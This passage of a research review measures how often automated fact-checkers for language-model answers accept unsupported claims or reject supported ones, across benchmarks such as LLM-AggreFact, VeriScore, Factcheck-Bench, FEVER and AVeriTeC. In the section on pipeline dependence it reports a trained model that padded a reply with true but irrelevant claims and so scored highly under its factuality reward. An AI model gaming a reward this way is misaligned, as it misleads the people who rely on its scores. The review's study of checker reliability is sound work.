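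Tuning the threshold can correct the estimated overall error rate while individual verdicts remain unreliable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the checker accepts 40 of these and rejects 40 supported ones. It rejects 100 claims in total, so its estimated error rate of 10% is correct, but 40 unsupported claims still reach the user. Tuning can therefore help certify a model's average error rate, as long as the model resembles those used for calibration, but it does not make a weak checker good at filtering out unsupported claims.

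### Checkers in late 2026

Scores on the benchmark have risen slowly since then. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models, and the best scored 77.6%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the highest published average was 79.5% by November 2026. Scores on ExpertQA have barely changed. GPT-4 scored 59.2% in 2024, and the six leading systems in November 2026 scored between 59.0% and 60.6%. Wrong or ambiguous labels may be part of the reason.

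Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, a system that combines three models. Two are cheap "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Unless both rate a claim as supported with high confidence, a general-purpose frontier model checks it too. Evidence against a claim counts only if two of the three models agree. The developers fixed the system in advance and ran it once on all 29,320 test claims. It scored 79.5%, level with the best single model.

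The paper gives both error rates for every dataset. On average, GauntletScore accepts 22.8% of unsupported claims and rejects 18.1% of supported ones. The next table compares it with GPT-4 Turbo on the ten datasets for which both have figures. Small differences mean little because the GPT-4 Turbo results come from the development half of the benchmark and the GauntletScore results from the test half.

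| Dataset | False accepts, GPT-4 Turbo | False accepts, GauntletScore | False rejects, GPT-4 Turbo | False rejects, GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 71% | 42% | 2% | 5% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum (interview summaries) | 59% | 42% | 4% | 9% |
| ExpertQA (answers to experts) | 47% | 41% | 32% | 40% |
| ClaimVerify (search-engine answers) | 47% | 31% | 7% | 14% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank (meeting summaries) | 30% | 27% | 8% | 12% |
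| LFQA (long answers) | 27% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| WiCE (Wikipedia sentences) | 26% | 7% | 15% | 29% |
| AggreFact-XSum (one-sentence news summaries) | 21% | 15% | 28% | 35% |
| REVEAL (reasoning steps) | 16% | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| FactCheck-GPT (ChatGPT's claims) | 15% | 11% | 26% | 27% |
| Average of the ten | 36% | 24% | 13% | 18% |

GauntletScore has fewer false accepts on all ten datasets and more false rejects on nine. Some of the improvement therefore comes from greater strictness, which a higher threshold could also have produced. Some of it is real, because false accepts fell by more than false rejects rose.

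GauntletScore still has the older weaknesses. AggreFact-CNN treats a summary of several sentences as one claim, and the typical error is a single wrong detail, such as a time or quantity, in an otherwise accurate summary. GauntletScore missed 24 of its 57 unsupported summaries. On XSum, whose summaries paraphrase heavily, it rejected 35% of supported claims. Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents read a sample of the errors on WiCE, and GauntletScore's own mistakes were mostly rejections of fair paraphrases or of claims with a trivial missing detail.

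RAGTruth gives the most favourable results for a model that writes from supplied text. Only 8% of its claims are unsupported. GauntletScore accepts 9.2% of the unsupported claims and rejects 15.1% of the supported ones, so about 0.9% of the claims it accepts are unsupported. If each answer had 20 independent claims and passed only when all of them were accepted, 17% of passing answers would contain at least one unsupported claim, and only 4% of fully supported answers would pass.

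A checker that rejects most claims can accept far fewer unsupported ones. The two decision models were jointly confident about 5,911 test claims, and 98.7% of these were supported. A checker that accepted only those claims would have a false accept rate of about 1.1%, close to the rate the strict rule requires. But it would also reject about 74% of supported claims, so almost no long answers would pass.

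### Current frontier models on their own

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a decision model called Jev on 495 claims, 45 from each dataset. GPT-6 Astra accepted 14.1% of the unsupported claims and Jev accepted 23.2%. The published counts imply that GPT-6 Astra rejected about 27% of the supported claims and Jev about 18%. Their balanced accuracies, averaged over the datasets, were 73.8% and 73.3%, so balanced accuracy again fails to show the difference in the share of unsupported claims accepted, which matters most to an enforcer. These averages are not comparable with the leaderboard's because the sample is small and one dataset contributed only four unsupported claims.

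Letting GPT-6 Astra reason more lowered its false accept rate only to 13.1%. However, the prompt in both runs prohibited written reasoning, and in most of the low-effort runs the model did no hidden reasoning either. A prompt with instructions to work through the document might give better results. The unnamed frontier model inside GauntletScore had a similar total error but a different split between false accepts and false rejects. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it accepted 20.5% of unsupported claims and rejected 20.3% of supported ones.

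Results outside LLM-AggreFact are more varied. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on whether the cited source supported each of 624 claims. The researchers had introduced factual errors and misleading citations, and 18.4% of the claims were supported. F1 for supported claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, with overlapping margins of error. Combined with the published agreement scores, these figures imply that Claude Opus 4.6 accepted about 3% of unsupported claims and rejected 32% of supported ones, while the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini accepted 14% and rejected 18%. Opus 4.6 was one of six models that proposed the labels before a person reviewed them, which may have helped its score.

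A false accept rate of 3% is low for this field, but the false rejections would still make a strict rule unusable. If errors were independent, a fully supported answer with seven claims would pass only about 7% of the time.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) has the best results on naturally occurring errors. On 101 claims labelled by one annotator, Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 unsupported claims, GPT-5.2 missed one, and false alarms were rare. With only 46 unsupported claims, zero misses is still consistent with a false accept rate of up to 6% at 95% confidence. The researchers also chose the sample so that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted half of the claims. If it accepts most claims in ordinary use, its misses are under-represented in the sample. A second, more lenient annotator labelled as supported 12 of the claims that GPT-5.2 had flagged, so a checker's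 false reject rate also depends on who labels the claims.

Checkers did well on legal text too. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) had a language model write 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court, some accurate and some distorted. The best checkers, which were given the full opinion, classified 97% of the claims correctly. Checkers were worse at detecting that an opinion said nothing on a point than at detecting a contradiction, and invented but plausible citations reduced accuracy the most. This matters because a model that fabricates a detail usually adds something its source never mentions. The high scores may partly reflect how the researchers made the errors, since a deliberate reversal of a court's ruling is easier to spot than many accidental mistakes.

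### What a second checker adds

Checkers with similar scores often reject different claims. Godbole and Jia found that on 5 of 14 datasets, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B both rejected fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), two small checkers judged 51.2% and 52.1% of 9,226 claims to be supported, but they gave the same verdict on only 74.9% of the claims.

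Such disagreement suggests that one checker could catch what another misses. Do Rosario and Atef's published counts can be used to calculate how much this would help for GPT-6 Astra and Jev.

| Rule for accepting a claim | False accept rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jev accepts | 23.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra accepts | 14.1% | 26.6% |
| Both accept | 12.1% | 30.6% |
| Either accepts | 25.3% | 14.1% |
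| Someone always picks the right verdict if either gives it | 12.1% | 14.1% |

Requiring both GPT-6 Astra and Jev to accept a claim lowers GPT-6 Astra's false accept rate by only two points, because Jev also accepted 24 of the 28 unsupported claims that GPT-6 Astra accepted. If the two made their mistakes independently, the rate would fall to 3.3%. The correlation between their false accepts is about 0.6, twice the value in Han's simulated example of repeated checks. The method in the last row of the table can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the answers, and even it accepts one unsupported claim in eight.

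The main benefit of combining these two models is lower cost. Do Rosario and Atef simulated a system that accepts Jev's verdict when Jev's confidence is high and otherwise sends the claim to GPT-6 Astra, which happened for about 30% of claims. The system cost $2.92 per thousand claims, compared with $8.93 for GPT-6 Astra alone. Its balanced accuracy was about the same as GPT-6 Astra's, but its false accept rate was 19.2%. When a similar share of claims was sent to GPT-6 Astra at random, the balanced accuracy was indistinguishable in the test from that of GPT-6 Astra alone.

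Combining three models in GauntletScore also adds little accuracy over using the strongest one alone. On the sample of 2,992 claims, the system scored 80.0% and its frontier model alone scored 79.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The combination rejected fewer supported claims but accepted more unsupported ones, as expected when evidence against a claim needs a second vote.

Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel, using

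effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. However many similar judges join, the number cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On a second dataset, the majority was right 77.7% of the time and the best member 84.2%, because weaker models outvoted it. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the first 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. People disagree on many of Kohli's sentence pairs, so the exact figures may not carry over to clearer claims.

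Panels can help when every member is weak. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested groups of models on finding errors in reasoning, which is a different task from comparing claims with documents. Two groups of open-weight models that deliberated scored about 80 on a balanced form of F1, 11 to 15 points above their best members. A group of frontier models scored 84.4, while GPT-5.4 alone scored 83.9. An enforcer who already uses the best available checker would probably gain little from adding weaker ones, and would gain most from adding one that makes mistakes on different claims.

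### When the document is wrong

The labels in these tests record only whether the source supports a claim, so none of the tests can measure how often a checker accepts a false claim that its source also makes. Such cases could be common for a chatbot that writes from web pages. Suppose one in five of its false claims copies a mistake on the page. A checker that reads the same page and judges support perfectly would accept all of these, so its false accept rate, measured against the truth, would be 20%. Reading the page more accurately would not lower that rate, and neither would using a panel of nine. The checker would need other sources and some way to decide between them. GauntletScore has components for both tasks, but Hobbs and Hinson switched them off for the benchmark, which supplies a single text for each claim and treats it as correct.

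## Tests in which the checker searches for evidence on long model answers

A checker that isn't given a document has to find its own evidence, usually after splitting the answer into claims. Both steps add errors, because the checker can overlook a false claim, judge a true claim without the context that made it true, or fail to find a page that supports it. Where published results give enough detail to calculate both error rates, most of these systems accept 3% to 44% of false or unsupported claims and reject 4% to 33% of true or supported ones.

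### From FActScore to VeriScore

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the design that most long-form scorers follow. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model split each sentence into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. For each fact, the checker retrieved five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and asked a language model whether the fact was true. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. Human annotators did the same work for $4 per biography and scored ChatGPT at 58.3%.

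The paper's best-known result, an error rate below 2%, applies to the overall score, not to individual verdicts. One version of the checker, built on a small LLaMA model, estimated ChatGPT's score at 58.7%, only 0.4 points too high, yet its F1 for finding unsupported facts was just 0.705. The estimate was accurate because false accepts and false rejects almost cancelled out. That makes precision and recall nearly equal, so the checker must have missed about 30% of the unsupported facts and rejected about 21% of the supported ones. A version that used ChatGPT as the judge did better on individual facts, with an F1 of 0.802, but overestimated the score by almost 7 points because most of its errors were false accepts.

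Wei and colleagues (2024) extended the method beyond biographies in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Their system, SAFE, rewrites each fact to make sense alone, drops facts that seem irrelevant to the question, and runs several Google searches on each remaining fact. More searching does not always help. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which SAFE rejected the statement that the actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support the statement, but SAFE reads only the short snippets that Google displays, and none stated it outright. In another case, repetitive and misleading snippets led SAFE to accept that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations.

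Both systems try to check everything in an answer, including statements that nobody could verify, such as "My grandpa assembled a TV." To avoid this, *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the necessary details of time and place. The extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace pronouns with names. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query, and a language model compares the claim with up to ten search results. *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents a faster version, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5. OpenAI's web-searching grader also works claim by claim.

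To choose a model for the last step, Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims against their search results. The annotators found 176 claims supported and 144 unsupported. The F1 scores that the paper reports for each group imply these error counts:

| Model | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected | F1, supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57 of 144 (40%) | 7 of 176 (4%) | 0.841 |
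| Claude 3 Opus | 47 of 144 (33%) | 15 of 176 (9%) | 0.839 |

Song and colleagues chose GPT-4o, which had the higher overall score. Someone enforcing a strict rule would probably have preferred Claude 3 Opus because it accepted fewer unsupported claims, but it still accepted a third of them, which is far too many for such a rule.

### What SAFE's validation measured

Wei and colleagues tested SAFE on 16,011 facts that crowdworkers had already labelled in the FActScore biographies. SAFE's labels matched the crowdworkers' labels on 72% of the facts. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76.

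These figures do not give a false accept rate or a false reject rate, because they do not separate the false facts that SAFE accepted from the true facts that it rejected. SAFE and the crowdworkers disagreed on 28% of the facts, and SAFE was wrong in about 24% of those cases, or 6.7% of all facts. That is 67 known mistakes per 1,000 facts. Suppose that 300 of those 1,000 facts were false. If all 67 mistakes were false facts that SAFE accepted, its false accept rate would be 22%. If all 67 were true facts that it rejected, its false reject rate would be 9.6%, with no known false accepts.

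The test also misses every mistake that SAFE shared with the crowdworkers, because the researchers re-examined only disagreements. If 5% of the 720 shared verdicts were wrong, SAFE would have made 36 more mistakes, or 103 in total. In the worst case, all 103 would be accepted falsehoods, and the false accept rate would be 34%. Shared mistakes are plausible because the crowdworkers relied on Wikipedia, and a Google search about a person often leads there too. To estimate how common they are, the researchers would have had to re-examine a random sample of the agreements as well.

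Some of SAFE's 76 wins may also be due to its access to the whole web, since the crowdworkers had to label a fact unsupported if Wikipedia did not support it. Min and colleagues took 30 facts that ChatGPT had written about little-known people and that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for three elsewhere on the web. For such facts, SAFE and the crowdworkers could both have read their evidence correctly and still disagreed. The validation used only biographies, although researchers have since tested SAFE on research reports.

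### Error rates on ChatGPT's answers

In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) labelled every step of the process, from splitting an answer into claims to correcting it. They used 94 ChatGPT answers, chosen partly because they seemed likely to contain errors. Of the 661 claims worth checking, 472 were true and 159 were false. The annotators could not settle the other 30, even after searching by hand.

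The best checker, which combined GPT-4 with Google, had an F1 of 0.63 on false claims. The paper also reports recall for true and false claims separately, which gives both error rates.

| Checker | Evidence | False accept rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Web | 20% | 29% |
| Perplexity.ai | Web | 24% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Web | 38% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Wikipedia | 40% | 33% |
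| LLaMA, tuned to follow instructions | Web | 44% | 20% |
| LLaMA, tuned to follow instructions | Wikipedia | 44% | 26% |

The F1 scores exaggerate the GPT-4 checker's lead. Its published precision fits a test set in which about 28% of the claims were false, while the other checkers' figures fit about 19%. Wang and colleagues may have counted the 30 unsettled claims as false when scoring the GPT-4 checker and left them out when scoring the others. With 19% false claims, the GPT-4 checker's F1 would be about 0.53, the same as Perplexity.ai's.

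Searching the web instead of Wikipedia lowered the false reject rate by 6 or 7 points but hardly changed the false accept rate. A larger source contains support for more true claims but helps less in detecting false ones, because few pages explicitly deny a falsehood that a chatbot has just invented.

### When the search finds nothing

If the search finds no support for a true claim, most checkers treat the claim as false. VeriScore originally had separate verdicts for contradicted and inconclusive claims, but Song and colleagues merged the two because contradictions were rare. In their sample of 320 claims, the search results contradicted 9 and left 135 undecided. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) found a similar pattern in more recent models. It tested six models on three kinds of prompts, and in every case more claims were unsupported than contradicted. A rejection therefore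 usually means that the checker found nothing conclusive, which is weak evidence that the claim is false.

*Factcheck-Bench* shows how many errors missing evidence can cause. The annotators first tried to judge each claim from five passages that software had retrieved. They could not settle 222 of the 661 claims this way, so they searched by hand and found that 125 were true and 76 were false, while 21 remained undecided. Even a checker that read the five passages perfectly would reject 125 of the 472 true claims, a false reject rate of 26%, if it rejected every claim the passages did not settle. If it accepted those claims instead, it would accept 76 of the 159 false ones, a false accept rate of 48%. A third verdict, such as "not enough evidence", would be more accurate, but the enforcer would still have to deliver or block the claim.

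The effect on the false reject rate is easy to calculate. If the search finds adequate support for a share c of true claims, and the checker wrongly rejects a share r of those, then

false reject rate = 1 − c(1 − r).

With c at 90% and r at 2%, the false reject rate is about 12%. As shown earlier, this rate must be about 0.5% for a strict rule to pass 90% of entirely true 20-claim answers. Even with a reader that made no errors, the search would have to find support for about 99.5% of true claims.

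These false rejections are more common on some subjects than others. The 125 true claims that needed a manual search mostly concerned specialist topics or facts little known outside a particular country, region or company. The harbour wall claim in the lighthouse example was of this kind. A strict rule would therefore block more true answers about small towns and minor historical figures than about capital cities and presidents, even if the model were equally accurate on both.

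Some claims are hard to confirm even when the search works well. Min and colleagues examined 30 errors by the ChatGPT version of their checker and found that in 70% the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the fact. To show that an actor did not appear in a film, for instance, the checker may have to read the whole page and notice that the film is missing. Other claims combine facts that no single page connects. Song and colleagues found no evidence for or against one such claim, that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. They also read the full web pages for 15 claims that the snippets had left undecided, which confirmed only one. Two were too vague to check, and further searching on the other 12 produced only weak evidence against one.

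### Claims that answer the question directly

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer test, JSFactCheckBench, to measure how well checkers do on the claims that users care about most. It contains 1,913 claims from 170 answers by eleven models. The 85 questions concern misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Three professional annotators judged each claim as of a stated date, using pages from 1,397 approved web domains. They also recorded whether the claim answered the question directly or was supplementary. The labels cost about $7.50 per claim. At that price, the 7,000 labels needed for a 99% target would cost about $52,500.

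Six models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and four open Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion parameters) then judged 1,738 of the claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. With the relevant web page supplied, all six were less accurate on claims that answered the question directly than on supplementary ones, by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points. Three of the six gaps were statistically significant. GPT-5.1 scored 70.7% on direct answers and 74.7% on supplementary claims, and Sonnet 5 scored 67.0% and 77.0%. The two groups of claims had nearly the same mix of verdicts, so the mix does not explain the gaps.

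Average accuracy hides this problem because supplementary claims were about 2.5 times as common as direct answers. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy of the six models, but among the four best it was the least accurate on direct answers. An enforcer who relied on the average would overestimate the checker's accuracy on the part of the answer that users are most likely to act on. A certificate would therefore need separate error rates for direct answers.

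Niwa and colleagues also varied the amount of text they gave the models. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts.

| Evidence | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 | Llama-3.1-Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549 | 0.600 | 0.444 |
| The deciding passage | 0.770 | 0.753 | 0.691 |
| A longer extract from the same page | 0.701 | 0.718 | 0.569 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.458 |

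The two commercial models lost accuracy when they had to find the right passage on a page, but almost no more when they also had to choose between pages. Llama-3.1-Swallow, one of the open models, did only slightly better with ten pages than with no evidence. The researchers made sure the extracts always included the deciding passage. An ordinary search may not return that passage, so these results leave out the retrieval failures that caused so many false rejections in *Factcheck-Bench*.

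Adding the user's question and the model's full answer to the prompt caused another kind of error. The instructions were to judge only the claim and to use the rest of the text to work out what the claim referred to. But one open model, LLM-jp-4, went from labelling 54% of claims as supported to labelling 93%. The annotators had found only 53% of the claims supported, so LLM-jp-4 must have accepted at least about 85% of the rest. The other open models also became much less accurate, apparently because they treated the surrounding answer as evidence. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 were much less affected.

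### Errors in claim extraction

Showing the checker less of the answer avoids that bias but makes claims easier to misunderstand. Metropolitansky and Larson address this trade-off in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025). They check whether each extracted claim follows from the original text, whether the claims together cover everything verifiable, and whether each claim keeps the context needed to judge if it is true.

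Poor coverage directly raises the false accept rate, because false claims that are never extracted reach the user unchecked. If the extractor misses a share m of false claims and the checker accepts a share a of the others, then

overall false accept rate = m + (1 − m)a.

In *Factcheck-Bench*, ChatGPT failed to identify 46 of the 277 sentences that contained a factual statement (17%). If false claims were as likely as true ones to be in those sentences, a checker with a 20% false accept rate on the remaining claims would have an overall rate of about 34%, counting the unchecked false claims as accepted.

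SAFE can lose claims at the step that removes irrelevant facts. Song and colleagues ran this step on five texts containing 211 claims. It removed 11% of the claims, and more than half of those were relevant, so about 6% of all claims were relevant but went unchecked. One of these was the construction date of an Italian castle, in an answer to a question about beautiful castles. If an extractor loses 6% of false claims, the overall false accept rate cannot fall below 6%, even if the checker makes no errors. That is seven times the 0.86% limit for a strict rule on 20-claim answers.

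Missing context can lead to a wrong verdict. VeriScore's validation included the extracted claim "Jessica Barboza was born in São Paulo, Brazil." Several people have that name, and the three annotators each reached a different verdict. A checker that finds the wrong Jessica Barboza could reject a true claim or accept a false one.

Splitting a sentence can also remove the part that needs checking. Another claim was that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. An extractor could turn this into one claim about the victory and another about the reputation. Both could be true even if the victory did little for his reputation, in which case the checker would accept a false sentence.

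Metropolitansky and Larson built Claimify, a claim extractor that detects when a sentence has several plausible meanings and the context does not show which one is right. It covered the verifiable content more accurately than the methods they compared it with, and was the least likely to omit context that affected the verdict. In their test, 99% of its claims followed from the original text. At that rate, if the errors were independent, 18% of 20-claim answers would contain at least one claim that the model never made. An enforcer would also have to decide whether to deliver ambiguous sentences unchecked, which would exempt them from the rule, or block them, which would remove some true statements.

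Later measurements show that extraction is also unstable. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half. Under a strict rule, an answer could therefore pass on one run and fail on the next, even if the answer, the evidence and the model that gives the verdicts stayed the same. Two of the researchers also read 300 extracted claims and agreed that 24 were not claims. In JSFactCheckBench, 9% of the extracted claims were impossible to evaluate, even though the extractor's last step was meant to remove such cases.

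### How much the scores depend on the pipeline

Amatya and colleagues tested five published methods for training models to be more factual on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and compared the results with the original model. None produced a substantial improvement, and changing the scoring method often had a larger effect than changing the training method. The table shows results for the original model. The first three rows give the average share of claims that the scorer counted as supported. The last row gives accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where a language model compares short answers with reference answers.

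| Change in scoring | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies: stop giving credit for irrelevant claims | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| Answers to general instructions: stop giving credit for irrelevant claims | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| Biographies: use the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search | 35.1% | 14.0% |
| TruthfulQA: replace GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as the judge | 41.6% | 46.6% |

The choice of evidence had the largest effect. Using Wikipedia instead of web search lowered the biography scores of every model that wrote full answers by about 20 points. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search supported, while web search supported nearly every claim that Wikipedia did. Most of the drop therefore reflects facts that Wikipedia lacks or passages that the search within the article missed. The switch also moved two of the trained models from below the original model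 to above it, so the scorer's errors did not affect all models equally.

Jafari and colleagues give the same Llama model an even lower score on biographies, 8.0%. They also retrieved evidence from Wikipedia, but tested biographies of different people and used a different search method. The share of supported claims for this one model was therefore 35%, 14% and 8% in three tests. If a rule required at least 30%, the model would pass in only one of them.

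Replacing GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as the judge also changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA verdicts, although the model scored much worse after two of the training methods with either judge.

Irrelevant claims that are true do not break a truthfulness rule, but they can make a model look more truthful than it is. When Amatya and colleagues asked one of the trained models for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it replied that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. Almost all the claims in this reply were true, and it scored 0.93 for factuality under the reward used in training. Filtering out irrelevant claims reduces this effect but introduces new errors. Where two human auditors agreed, they confirmed 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

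The same audit can be used to estimate VeriScore's error rates. Where the two auditors agreed on whether the web evidence supported a claim, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances and 65% of its rejections. In the original model's biographies, VeriScore accepted about 435 of every 1,000 claims. If the audit's percentages apply there, 13 of the accepted claims were unsupported and 198 of the 565 rejected claims were supported, which would give a false accept rate of about 3% and a false reject rate of about 32%. The true rates are probably higher, because this estimate excludes the claims on which the auditors disagreed, which are likely the hardest.

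Song and colleagues' original validation of VeriScore with GPT-4o implied almost the reverse, a false accept rate of 40% and a false reject rate of 4%. Both studies compared the checker's verdicts with human judgements of web search results, but they used different claims and annotators, and Song and colleagues kept the claims on which annotators had disagreed. An enforcer therefore cannot assume that a scorer's published error rates will hold in a new setting, even when the basic method is the same. They would have to measure the rates on the answers they want to certify, and again whenever the checker's model, search engine or extraction prompt changes.

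## FEVER and other tests on claims written by people

Researchers began testing fact-checking software on human claims, such as politicians' statements and viral posts, years before chatbots came into wide use. These tests usually allow a third verdict, "not enough evidence". Most report a single accuracy figure for all verdicts combined, so readers cannot calculate a false accept rate or a false reject rate. But they show how much a checker's accuracy depends on its evidence and how far it falls on an unfamiliar subject.

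### FEVER

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims based on Wikipedia. Annotators read a sentence from the introduction of a popular page, wrote a claim based on it, and then altered the claim, for example by negating it, swapping one person for another or making it more specific. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". For supported and refuted claims, they also selected the Wikipedia sentences that justified the label. When five annotators labelled the same 7,506 claims, their agreement score was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement.

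The FEVER score counts a "supported" or "refuted" verdict as correct only if the system also returns a complete set of sentences that establishes it. The first system scored 31.87%, or 50.91% without the evidence requirement. A system that always answered "not enough info" would have scored 33.3%, because that answer needs no evidence and the test set contains equal numbers of the three labels.

Progress was quick at first. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition held later that year with 23 teams. The winner labelled 68.21% of claims correctly, or 64.21% when correct labels also had to be backed by complete evidence, so only 4% of claims had the right label but incomplete evidence.

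After the competition, volunteers re-examined 618 claims on which at least one system had lost points. They found that Wikipedia could settle 87 claims labelled "not enough info", and they found 308 new sets of valid evidence for claims that already had a verdict. The sample favoured claims that many systems had got wrong, so the counts do not give an error rate for the whole dataset. They do show that comparing a system's evidence with a human's list can penalise the system for finding good evidence that the human missed.

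### Right verdicts on poor evidence

AVeriTeC, a later test, uses real claims that journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact and Africa Check had already investigated. The evidence comes from the web, and annotators recorded it as questions and answers. A fourth verdict covers conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.

The organisers of the 2025 competition supplied a fixed store of web documents. Entrants could use only open-weight models running on one graphics card with 23 GB of memory, and had an average of one minute per claim. The winning system, which Ullrich and Drchal (2025) describe in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, scored 0.33. It selects ten varied passages, adds the text around them, and passes at most 60,000 characters to a model with 14 billion parameters. The model writes questions about the claim, answers them from the passages and chooses a verdict, all in a single response.

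A system can score 0.33 even if more than a third of its verdicts are right, because a right verdict scores zero when the system's evidence covers too little of the annotators' evidence. A language model breaks the annotators' evidence into single facts and measures how many of them the system's evidence covers, and this coverage must reach a threshold. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that came second, which gave the right verdict on 69.2% of the development claims but scored only 0.271 on the test claims. If its verdicts were equally accurate on both sets, about 60% of its right verdicts on the test claims had evidence below the threshold.

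Some of those verdicts probably rested on good evidence that the annotators had not listed, as in FEVER. Others may have been little more than guesses. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 60% of AVeriTeC's training claims are refuted, so a system that always answered "refuted" would be right about most of them.

An enforcer would need a verifier to find good evidence, even though a right verdict on poor evidence still blocks or passes the right claim. Accuracy that comes from guessing depends on the mix of claims. A verifier that always answers "refuted" is usually right when most claims are false, but it would block every true claim from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. The enforcer would also need evidence to show a developer who disputed a rejection.

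Scores also depend heavily on the method of comparing evidence. Under the previous year's method, which compared the wording of the evidence, the organisers' baseline would have come first in 2025 with 0.50, and the eventual winner fifth with 0.41. Under the new method, the baseline scored 0.20 and tied for last place.

In 2026 the competition moved to claims that combine text with an image, and the best score was 0.5455 (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*). Entrants could use outside search engines and needed an evidence score of only 0.3, so the increase since 2025 does not measure progress.

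### Accuracy on unfamiliar subjects

Teams usually develop a checker for one test. Usmanova and colleagues ran the same systems on four: AVeriTeC, SciFact, ClimateCheck and ClimateFEVER. In SciFact, systems check biomedical claims written by experts against research abstracts. In ClimateCheck, they check social-media posts about the climate against 394,269 abstracts, and in ClimateFEVER, they check climate claims against Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts. SANCTUARY is another system from the 2025 competition.

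| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 28 | 33 | 35 | 24 |
| Simple word-based classifier, no evidence | 55 | 43 | 60 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no evidence | 64 | 47 | 54 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, retrieved evidence | 71 | 47 | 35 | 44 |
| 2025 AVeriTeC winner | 61 | 57 | 40 | 45 |
| SANCTUARY | 71 | 70 | 37 | 45 |

SANCTUARY was right on about 70% of the claims in AVeriTeC and SciFact, but did hardly better than chance on ClimateCheck. A classifier given only the text of the claim scored 23 points higher there. Social media posts use slang and hashtags that scientific abstracts do not, so the search often returns irrelevant papers. For example, the search for a post about vanishing ice caps returned an unrelated abstract on sea-surface temperature, and the checker answered "not enough information" about a claim that the research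 supports.

The classifier learned which words tend to go with which verdict. It cannot check whether a claim is true, so its 60% score shows that many of the verdicts can be guessed from the wording of the posts. A checker that relied on wording in this way could do well on the test but fail on text from a chatbot.

The accuracy of two Llama models rose by 14 to 22 points when the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with ones human annotators had chosen. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, showed a similar pattern on small samples of 63 AVeriTeC claims and 55 ClimateCheck claims.

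| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 69% |
| Passages from one keyword search | 38% | 60% |
| Passages from up to two rounds of search | 48% | 56% |
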